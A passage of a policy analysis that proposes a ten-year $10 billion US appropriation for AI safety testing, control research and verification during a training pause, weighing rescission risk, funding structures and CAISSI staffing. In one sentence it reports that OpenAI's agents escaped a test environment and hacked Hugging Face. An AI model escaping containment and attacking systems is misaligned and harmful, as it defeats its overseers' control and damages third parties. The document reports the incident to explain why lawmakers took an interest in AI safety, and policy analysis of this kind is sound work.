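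Other bills concern the government's power over AI companies. A House bill unveiled in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Besides granting the power to stop a model, Congress would have to appropriate money, in the same law or another one, for the experts who would decide when to use that power and for research while the model is stopped.

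The best-known pause proposal, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It also called for robust public funding of technical safety research but did not specify the amount, duration or source.

### Why support may fade during a pause

Political interest in AI safety has risen after visible incidents. The July shutdown bill followed a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had escaped a test environment. In November, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, cited the same hack when they formed a caucus on AI safety. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that the members plan to propose laws and respond quickly to future incidents.

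A successful pause might prevent the incidents that keep lawmakers interested. After three quiet years, some would probably argue that the danger had been exaggerated, even if the pause was why nothing had happened. Project BioShield faced a similar problem, because the absence of attacks could make its stockpile look unnecessary.

Suppose Congress appropriates $1 billion for preparation work in the first year of a pause, then 15 percent less each year as its support fades. The tenth appropriation would be $232 million, and all ten would total about $5.4 billion. Appropriating $10 billion at the start would avoid nine later votes, though a later Congress could still cancel the money.

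Support for the work might not fade if companies could not resume training without it. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). If a pause could end only after certain tests existed, AI developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a testing budget, but also a reason to lobby for easier tests.

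### A $10 billion program

A ten-year program of $1 billion a year would be a hundred times the size of CAISI's present budget. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have authorized only a tenth as much as such a program. The Commerce Department's $11 billion for chip research is closer in size, but the department had spent only about 5 percent of it after almost four years.

The model program below has a different funding plan for each kind of work. The amounts are illustrative.

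| Work | Ten-year total, $ billions | When the money is committed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing staff | 1.5 | Every year | Salaries come due as people work |
| Research grants | 3.5 | In full when the agency signs a four- or five-year grant | Laboratories can hire and plan, and signed grants are harder to cancel |
| Computing | 2.0 | In contracts of two or three years | Chips become outdated quickly |
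| Testing facilities | 1.0 | Mostly in the first two years | A half-finished facility is of little use |
| Verification technology | 1.0 | In purchase contracts, with payments for milestones | The government may be the only buyer |
| Reserve | 1.0 | As needs appear | Some needs will be unforeseen |

An agency can't easily protect staff by committing money early, because it normally can't pay in advance for work its employees will do years later. The positions in NIST's 2027 request cost about $470,000 each, including equipment and contracts. At that rate, $150 million a year would support about 320 positions. NIST had 93 positions for all of its AI work in 2026, so hiring that many people would take time.

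Verification technology, such as a monitor that records how a data center uses its chips, is used to check whether companies or other countries are obeying limits on AI training. Companies may not invest in developing it if they expect a pause to end before they can sell it. BioShield offered to buy medicines at a fixed price if development succeeded, and the same approach could work for monitors. But the government would have to specify what a successful monitor does, which may be harder than counting doses of a vaccine.

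Congress could make funds in the same law available for different lengths of time. For example, a draft 2027 bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would provide $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Of that, $94 million would have no expiry date.

The law for the model program would have five main provisions.

1. It would appropriate $1 billion for each fiscal year from 2028 to 2037. Every installment would be mandatory, have no expiry date and be exempt from automatic cuts.
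2. It would limit the money to testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, research on controlling them, verification technology, and the computing and facilities for that work. Promoting AI adoption and buying shares in companies would not qualify.
3. It would name several recipients and give each a minimum share. CAISSI would run the tests, the National Science Foundation would award university grants, and the Energy Department's laboratories would provide computing and facilities. Congress would create a nonprofit corporation for verification technology, so that nobody could void its agreement on the grounds used against Natcast.
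4. It would require agencies to sign the first grants within nine months. In later years they would have to commit at least 80 percent of each year's grant money by June 30.
5. It would order an independent review in year seven, so that supporters would have time to campaign and Congress could vote on renewal in year eight.

A ten-year advance appropriation could provide the same sums as mandatory funding and would be safer from reconciliation, but each installment would compete with other programs for that year's discretionary money. Mandatory funding avoids that competition, though appropriators can still cut it to pay for something else. The case for choosing mandatory funding is therefore fairly weak, and depends on whether Congress can offset its cost.

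Offsetting $10 billion would be difficult. Congress could exempt the program from its pay-as-you-go rules, as it did with the CHIPS Act money, or charge large AI companies a fee. Health insurance fees already help pay for patient-centered outcomes research. During a pause, a fee on training new models would raise little, so a fee on revenue from existing AI services would be steadier. Companies paying the fee might also press for a say in how the program spent the money.

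### Testing the program against the five losses

No American program has had all of these protections together, so the risk ratings in the table are inferences from programs that had some of them.

| Loss | Main protection | American evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress votes less next year | Congress enacts all ten installments at the start | The CHIPS research money arrived on schedule | Low |
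| Congress rescinds | Prompt grants to recipients in many states | The IRS lost two-thirds of its ten-year money | High after a change of party control |
| The executive withholds | No expiry date, fixed shares and deadlines | Agencies delayed grants in 2025 without asking Congress to cancel the money | Medium |
| The executive redirects | Narrow purposes and named recipients | Commerce moved research money to new company awards | Medium |
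| The funding law ends | Early review and a reserve | Outcomes research funding lapsed before Congress renewed it | Medium |

Congress could still cut the agencies' regular yearly AI budgets once the new money arrived, as it cut the BRAIN Initiative's base funding. At NIST the damage would be limited, because its entire AI appropriation for 2026 was $56 million. If Congress withdrew all of it, the program would still add a net $944 million a year. The National Science Foundation's existing AI grants would also be at risk. The law could require the foundation to keep funding them at their earlier level, but appropriators could override that requirement in any later spending act.

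The first installment would become available in October 2027. By the time a new president and Congress take office in January 2029, the program could have committed at most $2 billion. The other $8 billion would remain open to rescission because it would belong to years that had not begun, so no agency could commit it early.

Suppose each presidential term begins with a 30 percent chance that the new government cancels all money not yet committed. If the program commits each installment promptly, it would keep $2 billion after a cancellation in 2029, $6 billion after one in 2033 and all $10 billion after one in 2037. On average it would receive about $6.8 billion, compared with $5.4 billion from yearly votes with fading support. The advantage disappears if the chance of cancellation is above about 46 percent each term.

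The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ten-year law, since a government willing to cancel it would probably cut yearly funding too. The comparison also assumes that agencies could commit $1 billion in the first year, which seems doubtful because NIST committed only three-quarters of its AI money in 2025. Universities and national laboratories could spend far more than CAISI, and their many locations would give more members of Congress a reason to defend the program. That support probably matters more than the law's wording, judging by how differently Congress treated diabetes research and the IRS.

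**Withholding.** Because the money would not expire, a pocket rescission could not cancel it. Fixed payments to the nonprofit might have more protection than competitive grants, because the agency would have to make them. The law could also let recipients sue when an agency misses a deadline.

Lawsuits can still take more than a year, and a testing center can't easily keep its staff for that long without money. The law could allow each recipient to hold six months of operating money, which would protect against a short delay. Larger cash balances would make recipients safer, but Congress would find it harder to recover money from a recipient that performed badly.

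CAISSI's own history suggests that a general mission is not enough to prevent redirection. According to NIST (2026), its listed priorities in March 2026 began with spreading AI through the American economy and promoting American AI abroad, and also included secure deployment and competition with China. Part of the increase in the 2027 request is for publishing evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". A later administration could have other priorities, and a broad phrase such as "AI research and evaluation" would cover them all.

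Narrow purposes would make it easier to challenge a grant for something unrelated, but an agency could still choose weak projects within the allowed fields. Splitting the money among recipients would keep one department from redirecting the entire program, as Commerce did with most of the chip research money. It would also create some duplication, and probably more disputes over who does what.

If the law expired after ten years, a four-year grant signed in the tenth year would already have its full funding, so it could continue until year fourteen. Staff and computing would lose funding first. If the program still had half of its $1 billion reserve, it could keep working at its usual rate for six months. The outcomes research fund lapsed for less than three months before Congress renewed it, so six months might be enough for a program that Congress wanted to keep. The reserve would not help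 much if Congress had lost interest, as appropriators seem to have done with BRAIN's Cures money.

### Would a ten-year plan go out of date?

The main objection to this program is that nobody can plan AI research ten years ahead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to take over most of AI researchers' work within a few years.

If the group is right and no pause happens, AI could be doing most AI research early in the program's ten years. The program would then need to spend less on salaries and more on computing, and it would need people who could check the AI systems' work. Five-year grants for researchers to write tests by hand might become a poor use of money well before they ended.

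Progress could also be slower than the group expects, and human researchers would then remain important for much longer. If the program had already moved most of its grant money to computing, it might not have enough experienced people to design new tests.

If governments paused the training of more capable models, AI progress would be more likely to slow, and a plan for testing today's models might stay useful for several years. But researchers could still discover better methods, and the pause could fail or end early, so the program has to work under very different timelines.

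One response is to spend more at the beginning. Suppose Congress provided $2 billion in each of the first two years and $750 million in each of the next eight. By January 2029 the agencies could have committed $4 billion, leaving $6 billion for a new Congress to cancel instead of $8 billion. Agencies would also spend more of the money while the plan was still recent.

But front-loading helps only if agencies can use the extra money well. If they could commit no more than $1 billion a year at first, $2 billion would be unused by January 2029, and Congress could still cancel $8 billion in all. Agencies might avoid this by rushing out grants, but they would then do their heaviest spending before they had learned much. Front-loading seems best for facilities and for grants to laboratories that already have good proposals. It is a poor way to buy computing, since chips bought in 2028 will be old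 by 2032.

A larger reserve would leave more choices for later, but it would be harder to protect politically because unspent money attracts cuts and transfers. Congress moved about $2.3 billion out of BioShield's reserve without canceling the program. In the model program, a $1 billion reserve is enough to respond to some surprises. If the reserve were half the budget, supporters would have to defend $5 billion that had no recipients yet.

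Scheduled reallocation is probably the best of these answers. The law could guarantee each kind of work 60 percent of its total in the table and let the program move the other 40 percent every two years. Over the decade, $5.4 billion would stay where Congress put it and $3.6 billion could move among the five kinds of work. Including the reserve, 46 percent of the program's money could change use.

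If AI systems began doing most of the research, the program could move up to $1.4 billion from grants to computing over the decade. A two-year review cycle might still be too slow if progress came as fast as the AI Futures Project expects. The law could allow one emergency reallocation between reviews, limited to perhaps 10 percent of that year's money, with the reasons made public.

Who makes these decisions matters as much as the percentages. An agency head could use the flexible money to serve a new administration's priorities. A board with members from several institutions might resist, but it is not a reliable barrier, since the White House moved to dismiss three of public broadcasting's five directors in 2025. Limiting all reallocation to the purposes in the law would at least limit the damage, but it would also prevent the program from funding valuable kinds of safety work that nobody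 had thought of in 2027, unless Congress amended the law.

### Should the money depend on the pause?

Congress could provide the $10 billion only while a pause remained in force. This might win votes from members who see the program as temporary, and it would cost less if the pause were short. If a pause lasted three years, the program would receive $3 billion.

Funding tied to the pause would stop just as companies resumed training more capable models, when testing would be most urgent. Recipients would also have a financial reason to argue for a longer pause, which could make their safety findings less credible. Opponents of the program would have another reason to end the pause early. If the president could declare the pause over, that decision would cut off the funding without a vote in Congress.

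Congress could instead tie only part of the program's funding to the pause. Data center inspections to enforce a ban on training would be unnecessary once the ban ended, so money for them could stop a year or two later. Staff, research grants and testing facilities would keep their full ten-year funding. The end of the pause might also trigger an extra payment, since companies would soon have new models to test.

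The reverse condition would be stronger. Companies could not resume training until the testing program was funded and could show that specified tests worked, which would give developers a reason to defend its budget. But a hostile Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the tests, or remove the condition by amending the law. The condition would work best if Congress had already provided the money, so that companies were waiting only for the tests to be ready.

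### Talent, data and access to models

CAISSI's recent troubles did not come from a budget cut. They happened while the administration was requesting more money for the center. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. The center also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

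The White House has taken more control as well. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News quoted critics who worried about political pressure on the center's findings. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

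A ten-year appropriation would not settle this dispute, but Congress could attach rules to it. It could give the center's director a fixed term, require the center to publish its test results within a set time, except for dangerous details, and give outside researchers enough information to check those results. The fixed term might not survive a legal challenge if the president wanted to remove the director. Funding similar tests at a university or the nonprofit would provide a second source of results.

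Salaries are another obstacle. In its 2027 request, NIST budgets salaries of $143,913 a year for senior AI scientists and $169,279 for the most senior, while leading AI companies can pay several times as much. More money could create more positions without making their pay competitive. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, since nobody yet knew the right number. A nonprofit could pay more than the civil service, and secure funding would help it recruit people who would not leave a company for a job that might last one year.

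A pause might make hiring easier if companies reduced their research teams, but researchers could also move to countries without a pause or take jobs selling existing AI products. Having grants and positions ready in the first months would help the program recruit them before they made other plans.

Safety researchers also need data that companies hold, such as training records and incident reports. The most capable models may be available only inside the companies that made them. CAISSI has depended on voluntary agreements with developers, and in September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact. The British institute also works with companies to test models before release.

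Congress could require companies to give accredited testers access to unreleased models and to keep relevant records during a pause. The requirement would need strong security rules, because wider access would create more opportunities to steal or misuse a model. Without the requirement, researchers could use the program's $2 billion for computing to run openly available models on a large scale, but they would still need a company's permission to study its most capable models.
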